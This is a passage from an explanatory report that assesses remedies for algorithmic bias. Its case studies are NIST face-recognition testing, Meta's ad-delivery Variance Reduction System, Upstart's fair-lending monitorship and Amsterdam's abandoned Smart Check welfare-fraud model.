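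Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this large gap between Asian and white faces. That supports the case for diverse data, because developers in Asia probably train on more Asian faces. But NIST tested finished products rather than training the same algorithm on different data, so the result is only suggestive. The effect of public testing is even harder to isolate, because every algorithm in NIST's results took part in a public test.

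NIST continues to publish error rates by group. *FRTE Demographics* covers comparisons of two photographs, in a table last updated in March 2025, and notes that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. Better cameras or lighting could therefore narrow a gap in false negatives with no change in the algorithm. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a whole database.

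More recent NIST results, from May 2026, cover software that estimates people's ages. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities are both falling among the newest algorithms. In a test of age checks, the best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7%. These results are encouraging, but age estimation is a separate task from face recognition, so they do not establish that gaps in face recognition have closed.

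Whether a disparity has fallen can also depend on how one compares the groups. Suppose an old algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another. Its replacement reduces these rates to 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000. The second group's rate is still ten times the first's, but its members face a hundredth as many false matches per comparison. If the police then search a database 100 times as large, the expected number of false matches could return to its old level.

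A better algorithm helps only the people whose photographs it processes, so a police force that has not upgraded its software gets none of the benefit. In slides on progress from 2017 to 2026, Grother, who works on NIST's tests, describes broad and lasting gains in accuracy but lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition matches as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators found more false positives in stores serving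 mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

These cases show that errors can still do serious harm, but nobody can calculate a trend from them. That would require knowing how many searches the police ran each year, the race of the people they searched for, and how many wrongful arrests went undocumented.

### Meta's system for housing, job and credit adverts

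The evidence is better for Meta's Variance Reduction System, which both an official reviewer and independent researchers have tested in use. Meta built the system under the 2022 settlement described earlier, and also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government had alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics when choosing who saw housing adverts.

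An advert can reach an unbalanced audience even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) explain in *Into the Unknown* that platforms favour users who seem likely to respond, and that competition makes some users more expensive to reach. In one earlier study, adverts for careers in science and technology reached more men than women partly because other advertisers bid more for women's attention.

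Meta decides which advert a user sees by holding an auction. As Imana and colleagues describe it, each advert has a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Meta's software normally sets the bid for the advertiser, and the Variance Reduction System can raise or lower that bid by multiplying it. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 2, a 3% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.07, so it loses to a rival worth 0.08. If too few women have seen the advert and the next user resembles the women who haven't seen it, the system might multiply the bid by 1.5. The total value then rises to 0.10, and the housing advert wins.

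The part of the system that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but does not receive the user's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly.

The settlement measures imbalance by comparing two sets of shares. A group's eligible share is its share of all the adverts that Meta showed to the targeted users in the previous 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of the showings of this particular advert. The settlement calls the difference variance, though it is not the usual statistical quantity:

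variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

For one set of test adverts, Imana and colleagues estimated eligible shares of 42% for Black users and 58% for white users. If 62% of the showings go to Black users and 38% to white users, the variance is ½ × (20 + 20), or 20 percentage points. A fifth of all showings would have to move from Black users to white users to match the eligible shares.

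### What the reviewer measured

The official reviewer is Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, it checks how many housing adverts stay within the agreed limits. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these results for adverts shown at least 300 times.

| Measure | Limit on variance | Required share of adverts within the limit | Actual share |
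|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10 points | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5 points | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race | 10 points | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race | 5 points | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, and its results for race had improved. In an earlier report on the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse found 81.3% of adverts within the 10-point limit and 58.8% within the 5-point limit.

These figures compare Meta's results with a target, not with what would have happened without the system. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match mainly confirms that Meta's arithmetic was right. Meta does not ask users for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and locations. Guidehouse also tested parts of the process on artificial data and found, for example, that the results for race were sensitive to how confident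 Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group.

The targets also give small and large adverts equal weight. Imana and colleagues examined the possible effect using about 33,000 political adverts. For race, 19% of adverts are allowed to exceed the 10-point limit. If these were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all showings. The researchers had no evidence that Meta was treating large adverts differently, but the settlement would have allowed it. They recommend separate targets for adverts of different sizes.

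### What the outside test found

The paired adverts that Imana and colleagues ran, described earlier, provide the missing comparison, because the system was on for only one advert in each pair. The researchers turned it on by labelling that advert as a housing advert. None of the adverts was for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing advert would have broken Meta's rules.

The variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 tests without the system and below 5 points in 15 of them with it. This is strong evidence that the system itself reduced the imbalance. There was less variance by gender to reduce, because it was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 tests without any correction.

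The improvement also meant that adverts reached fewer people, as described earlier, and that the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12%. Advertisers paid this increase because the system did not create a budget for the extra bids.

The system may have achieved much less for other adverts. Austin (2023), then a Meta vice president, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company had extended it to US employment and credit adverts. The settlement did not require this or set targets for it. Imana and colleagues ran an advert for a hair product under each label, on three audiences.

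| Label on the advert | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

For adverts labelled as employment or credit, the variance stayed above the 10-point limit that applies to housing. The test covered only one product and three audiences, which is too few to establish how the system treats every job advert. But job applicants can't assume that Meta corrects job adverts as strictly as housing adverts.

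None of these tests tracked what happened to people after they saw an advert. Even if an advert reaches a balanced audience, one group can end up with few viewings or tenancies because landlords reject its members. A full evaluation would need data from landlords, employers and lenders as well as from Meta.

### Splitting the budget

Some of the cost may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an advertiser's budget between demographic groups and running a separate campaign for each. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

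Corpus and Koenecke adapted the idea for a US state agency that was using Google to advertise help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 its adverts had gone disproportionately to users Google labelled as male. Separate campaigns for men and women would have left out everyone whose gender Google could not infer. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so excluding them could create another disparity.

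The researchers therefore allocated part of the budget to users of unknown gender. When they ran the new campaigns in January and February 2025, the imbalance fell, at a lower cost than targeting every user by gender. The measurements before and after the change came from different months, so seasonal differences in who searches for business advice may have affected the comparison. The results also depend on Google's guesses about users' gender.

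An employer or landlord could not copy this method directly. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* states that adverts in the protected categories must go to all genders and, with some exceptions in Europe, to all ages from 18 up. These rules stop advertisers from excluding women but also from setting aside money to reach them, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

### Where the arrangement stands in 2026

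Corpus and Koenecke (2026) describe the Variance Reduction System as still in use. Meta still had special rules for housing, employment and financial adverts in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

The outside checks are less secure. When the parties agreed on the targets in 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight and regular reviews would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to prove to the court that its system works. An extension would be surprising, since the department has turned against disparate-impact rules.

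### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart provides software that banks use to approve and price consumer loans. Its model considers applicants' education as well as ordinary credit data. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students were charged more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

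Before the monitoring began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores and began using graduates' average incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

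Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that a disparity remained for Black applicants, whose impact ratio was below 0.90. The monitor used this threshold instead of the more lenient 0.80. It found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, but its method could not detect proxies that the model might create internally by combining inputs.

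The monitor then looked for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that would meet the lender's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity. Under US law, the existence of such an alternative can make a disparate impact unlawful even if the original model predicts well. The monitor trained many versions of the model with different settings and combinations of inputs, rejected most of them, and examined two of the rest in detail.

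| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | At least 0.90 |
| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in investors' and lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The points are units of Upstart's own error measure, which combines the risk of default with the chance of early repayment. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so they are biased against any model that predicts differently. Upstart would have gained from either alternative because it earns a fee on each accepted loan, but it could have lost business later if investors' returns had fallen.

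### How accurate is accurate enough?

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much extra error an alternative model could acceptably have. The invented results below, from testing two models on the same five sets of borrowers, show why that limit matters.

| Test set | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 114 | 4 |
| 3 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
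| 4 | 105 | 108 | 3 |
| 5 | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| Average | 100 | 103 | 3 |

Upstart compares the models on each test set. The alternative is worse every time, which chance is unlikely to explain, so Upstart would reject the alternative. The monitor considers how precisely the tests measure the existing model's average error, which has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The alternative's average error is only 3 points higher, which is within that range, so the monitor would accept it.

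Upstart's comparison can detect a difference that is real but too small to matter. It also favours the existing model, which developers have built to do well on this measure. The monitor's range is wide when there are few test sets, so an alternative can pass just because nobody has measured the existing model well. For Upstart's real model, the range was about 10 points with the monitor's original tests and about 5 with more tests. Model 2 passed under both ranges, and Model 4 failed under both.

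The monitor trained two simplified models on older loans to see whether small differences last. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. It was better in two of five subsets of the later loans. This suggests that an advantage in testing can disappear once conditions change, but the evidence is limited because the monitor had used some later data to choose the less discriminatory model's inputs, and neither model was the one Upstart used.

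A better way to settle the dispute would be to decide in advance how much extra error would matter in practice, perhaps based on when the company would replace its own model. The monitor reported that some lenders do this. A lender that tolerates a 5% decline in accuracy before rebuilding its model would struggle to justify rejecting the same decline when it would reduce a racial disparity.

### What Upstart adopted

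Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so it never had to decide whether to use Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It now searches for alternatives before model updates if a group's impact ratio is below 0.90 and the disparity is statistically significant. But it rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy. The monitor warned that if the standard is too strict, a lender might search diligently but almost never adopt the alternatives it finds.

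Upstart also developed its own search method, in which a second model looks for disparities and the main model learns to reduce them. The company planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost. It said the method could bring substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this.

The monitoring therefore improved Upstart's procedures but did not establish that Black applicants became more likely to get a loan. To show that, the monitor would have had to publish the impact ratio for Black applicants under the new model and compare it with the trend at other lenders. The monitor also did not review marketing or the handling of existing loans. The final report warns that a lender can have equal approval rates because its marketing has screened out disadvantaged applicants.

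The Upstart monitor found some higher interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but considered the differences too small to investigate further. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) nevertheless says that the monitor did not find pricing disparities.

### Comparing algorithms with human lenders

A biased model may still be an improvement if the alternative is a more biased loan officer. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared interest rates on US mortgages that carried government-backed guarantees. The guarantees protect lenders against most losses from default, so differences in risk cannot easily explain why borrowers of one race pay more than similar borrowers of another.

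Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk. An early version of the study reported that online lenders' algorithms discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. In the published version, online lenders had smaller disparities than other lenders on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but about the same disparities on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The disparity evidently persists without a face-to-face meeting, perhaps because software can also learn which borrowers are less likely to shop around.

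*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the effect of a single change. It examines the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered government-guaranteed loans to small US businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned businesses increased.

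This evidence from actual loans before and after a change suggests that taking decisions away from staff can reduce discrimination. But the lenders bore no credit risk and did not have to predict who would repay. The banks had automated their paperwork, which also made small loans cheaper to process. A model trained on past defaults could bring back a disparity that this kind of automation had removed.

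Neither study compared Upstart's model with loan officers assessing the same applicants. A bank considering the software could do so by having both the model and the bank's loan officers assess every application for a few months, and recording whom each would have approved and at what interest rate.

### Testing explanations in real decisions

None of these cases can show whether explanations reduce discrimination, because the companies made other changes. The named face-recognition companies changed their software, Meta changed its bids, and Upstart changed its inputs and testing. The experiments described earlier compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, but they took place in artificial settings and had mixed results.

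A lender could test whether explanations reduce discrimination by showing them to loan officers in randomly chosen branches. Every branch would use the same model, and the lender would compare branches with and without explanations on the gap in approval rates between group B and other applicants. It would also need to track repayments and interest rates, in case officers approved more people from group B but lent to the wrong applicants or on worse terms.

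Such a test would need about 35,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point change in the gap, assuming approval rates near 50% and equal numbers from each group. It would need more if practices varied between branches. At 1,500 applications a year, the lender would take over 23 years to collect enough, so only a large bank or several lenders working together could run the test.

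## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, where all three remedies were tried

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city chose a readable model, tested it repeatedly for bias and corrected its training data, and so tried a version of all three remedies on one system.

Much of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces MIT Technology Review's article. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes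 how the reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the new ones led to much the same conclusions.

### What the model was for

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and refers doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. An investigation may also delay payment to the applicant. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

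Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial sorting. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share that found a real problem, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to pay back the excess. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing debt mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

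Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and in the resulting scandal nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register for government algorithms, also lists income and housing situation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which produces a readable curve for each input, so that staff could see which facts had raised someone's score.

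The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

Developers trained the model on the results of 3,400 past investigations. These records covered only people the city had chosen to investigate, and the city admitted that staff applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

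### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

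The city decided to equalize the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate (last row) more a measure of efficiency. By that measure, the model treated Dutch nationals worse.

The city's choice is reasonable but has a weakness. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch nationals and 60% of the others warranted investigation, according to the city's labels. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of everyone in each group, it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. This gap would be smaller among ordinary applications, because most of them need no investigation and the two measures are therefore nearly equal.

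### The first test and the correction

In May 2022, the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

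The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction: they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training records by both nationality and label. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases. For example, if the data contained 100 people from each group, 40 Western and 60 non-Western cases might be investigation-worthy. Weighting those 40 cases by 1.25 and those 60 by 0.83 would make each set count as about 50 cases. Swapping the weights for the remaining cases would remove the relationship between nationality and label in the training data.

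Reweighting is a sensible repair if staff had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly. If the difference between the groups was real, reweighting makes the model's predictions worse, and it cannot show which is true.

In tests, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

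Other gaps remained or grew. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants increased substantially. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged, and this gap also widened. The theorems described earlier show that a model cannot be equal on every measure when base rates differ, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls trade-offs like these mathematically unavoidable.

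### The live pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on real applications. According to its register entry, the city planned the pilot for April to July 2023, but Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The reporters found that applicants with children also had a higher risk of being wrongly flagged, and that the city had not checked for this.

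The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right. This comparison is uncertain because the published accounts conflict. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so the city could not compare the two directly.

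The model probably flagged too many applicants because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low, given that cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The correction for nationality might have overshot among new applicants, but that would not directly account for the change by sex, since the city had not corrected for sex.

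The pattern in the pilot resembled the caseworkers' own bias, and investigators' judgements might explain both. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator later finds nothing to pursue. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than other applicants, both the caseworkers and the model would appear biased against those groups. Nobody has tested this, and the first version's results, which also depended on experts' judgement, showed the opposite pattern.

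Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, or 10%. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 160 men and 195 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The reporters also compared several other groupings, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

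The pilot is good evidence that passing the earlier tests did not guarantee fair results in use. It is weak evidence about how biased the model would have been over several years, and it cannot show that every welfare model would fail, because it involved only one city's model, trained on a few thousand cases and corrected in one way.

### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. A pilot of this size could hardly have provided that certainty. Even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 10% of men and 10% of women in the pilot, the true rates could still have differed by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

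De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have added about 6,400 applications and, if the model had stayed the same, more than halved the uncertainty. But the extra testing could have exposed more people to needless investigations, unless the city had gone back to checking flags without consequences for applicants.

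In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

### What each remedy contributed

The readable model made outside scrutiny easier, because reporters could invent an applicant and see how each fact affected the score. But to find out which groups the model wrongly flagged, the city and the reporters counted its mistakes rather than reading its curves. The curves also did not explain the reversal in the pilot, which may have come from changes that a model's curves don't show, either in the applicants or in the investigators' judgements.

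Of the three remedies, repeated testing contributed most. It exposed the first version's bias, showed that caseworkers were biased too, and gave the city grounds to stop before it adopted the model permanently. A single audit after the reweighting would have supported continuing. But the city did not test for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing ever smaller groups would have required far more than 1,600 applications.

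Reweighting removed the gap it targeted, but only in the test data. The city didn't add new people to the training data or correct any labels, so the project provides little evidence about whether more diverse data would have worked. To get such data, the city could have investigated a random sample of applications, including ones that caseworkers considered unremarkable, and trained the model on the results. The data would have resembled the city's real applicants, but the city would have had to investigate many people without any grounds for suspicion.

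The public register entry does not reflect these findings. It lists Smart Check as out of use, but after an update in September 2025 it still described the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Whether the city should have built it

The city's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had objected long before the pilot. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In response to the council's comments, they used fewer inputs and left out age, but the council still did not support the plan. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

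The city went ahead despite the council's call to end the project. The council could influence the design but had no power to stop the project. The city's guide to public involvement, *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* (openresearch.amsterdam), credits the council with "valuable input" and mentions that the project ended, but leaves out the council's call to end it.

De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. His explanation does not address their argument about proportionality. Officials had a better answer, which was that the existing system had faults. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city wanted to check only people who needed checking. If a model could do that more accurately than caseworkers, fewer innocent people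 would be investigated.

The low rate of fraud affects any method of choosing whom to investigate, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Random checks would treat groups evenly, but with fraud in 3% of applications, the city would have to investigate about 33 people to find one case. The council's argument is strongest against a model that selects no better than caseworkers, and the pilot's model did no better. Nobody could have known that in 2022 without some kind of test, but the city could have kept testing on past applications before it put anyone at risk.

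De Zwart's objection would apply even to an accurate model. He questions whether a government may judge people by data about past behaviour, and suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International, which takes a similar position, called in June 2026 for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Safeguards may not persuade the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not overcome their basic opposition.

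Bodaar now says the city will not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds the decision difficult because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found biased in its own tests. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and adds that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
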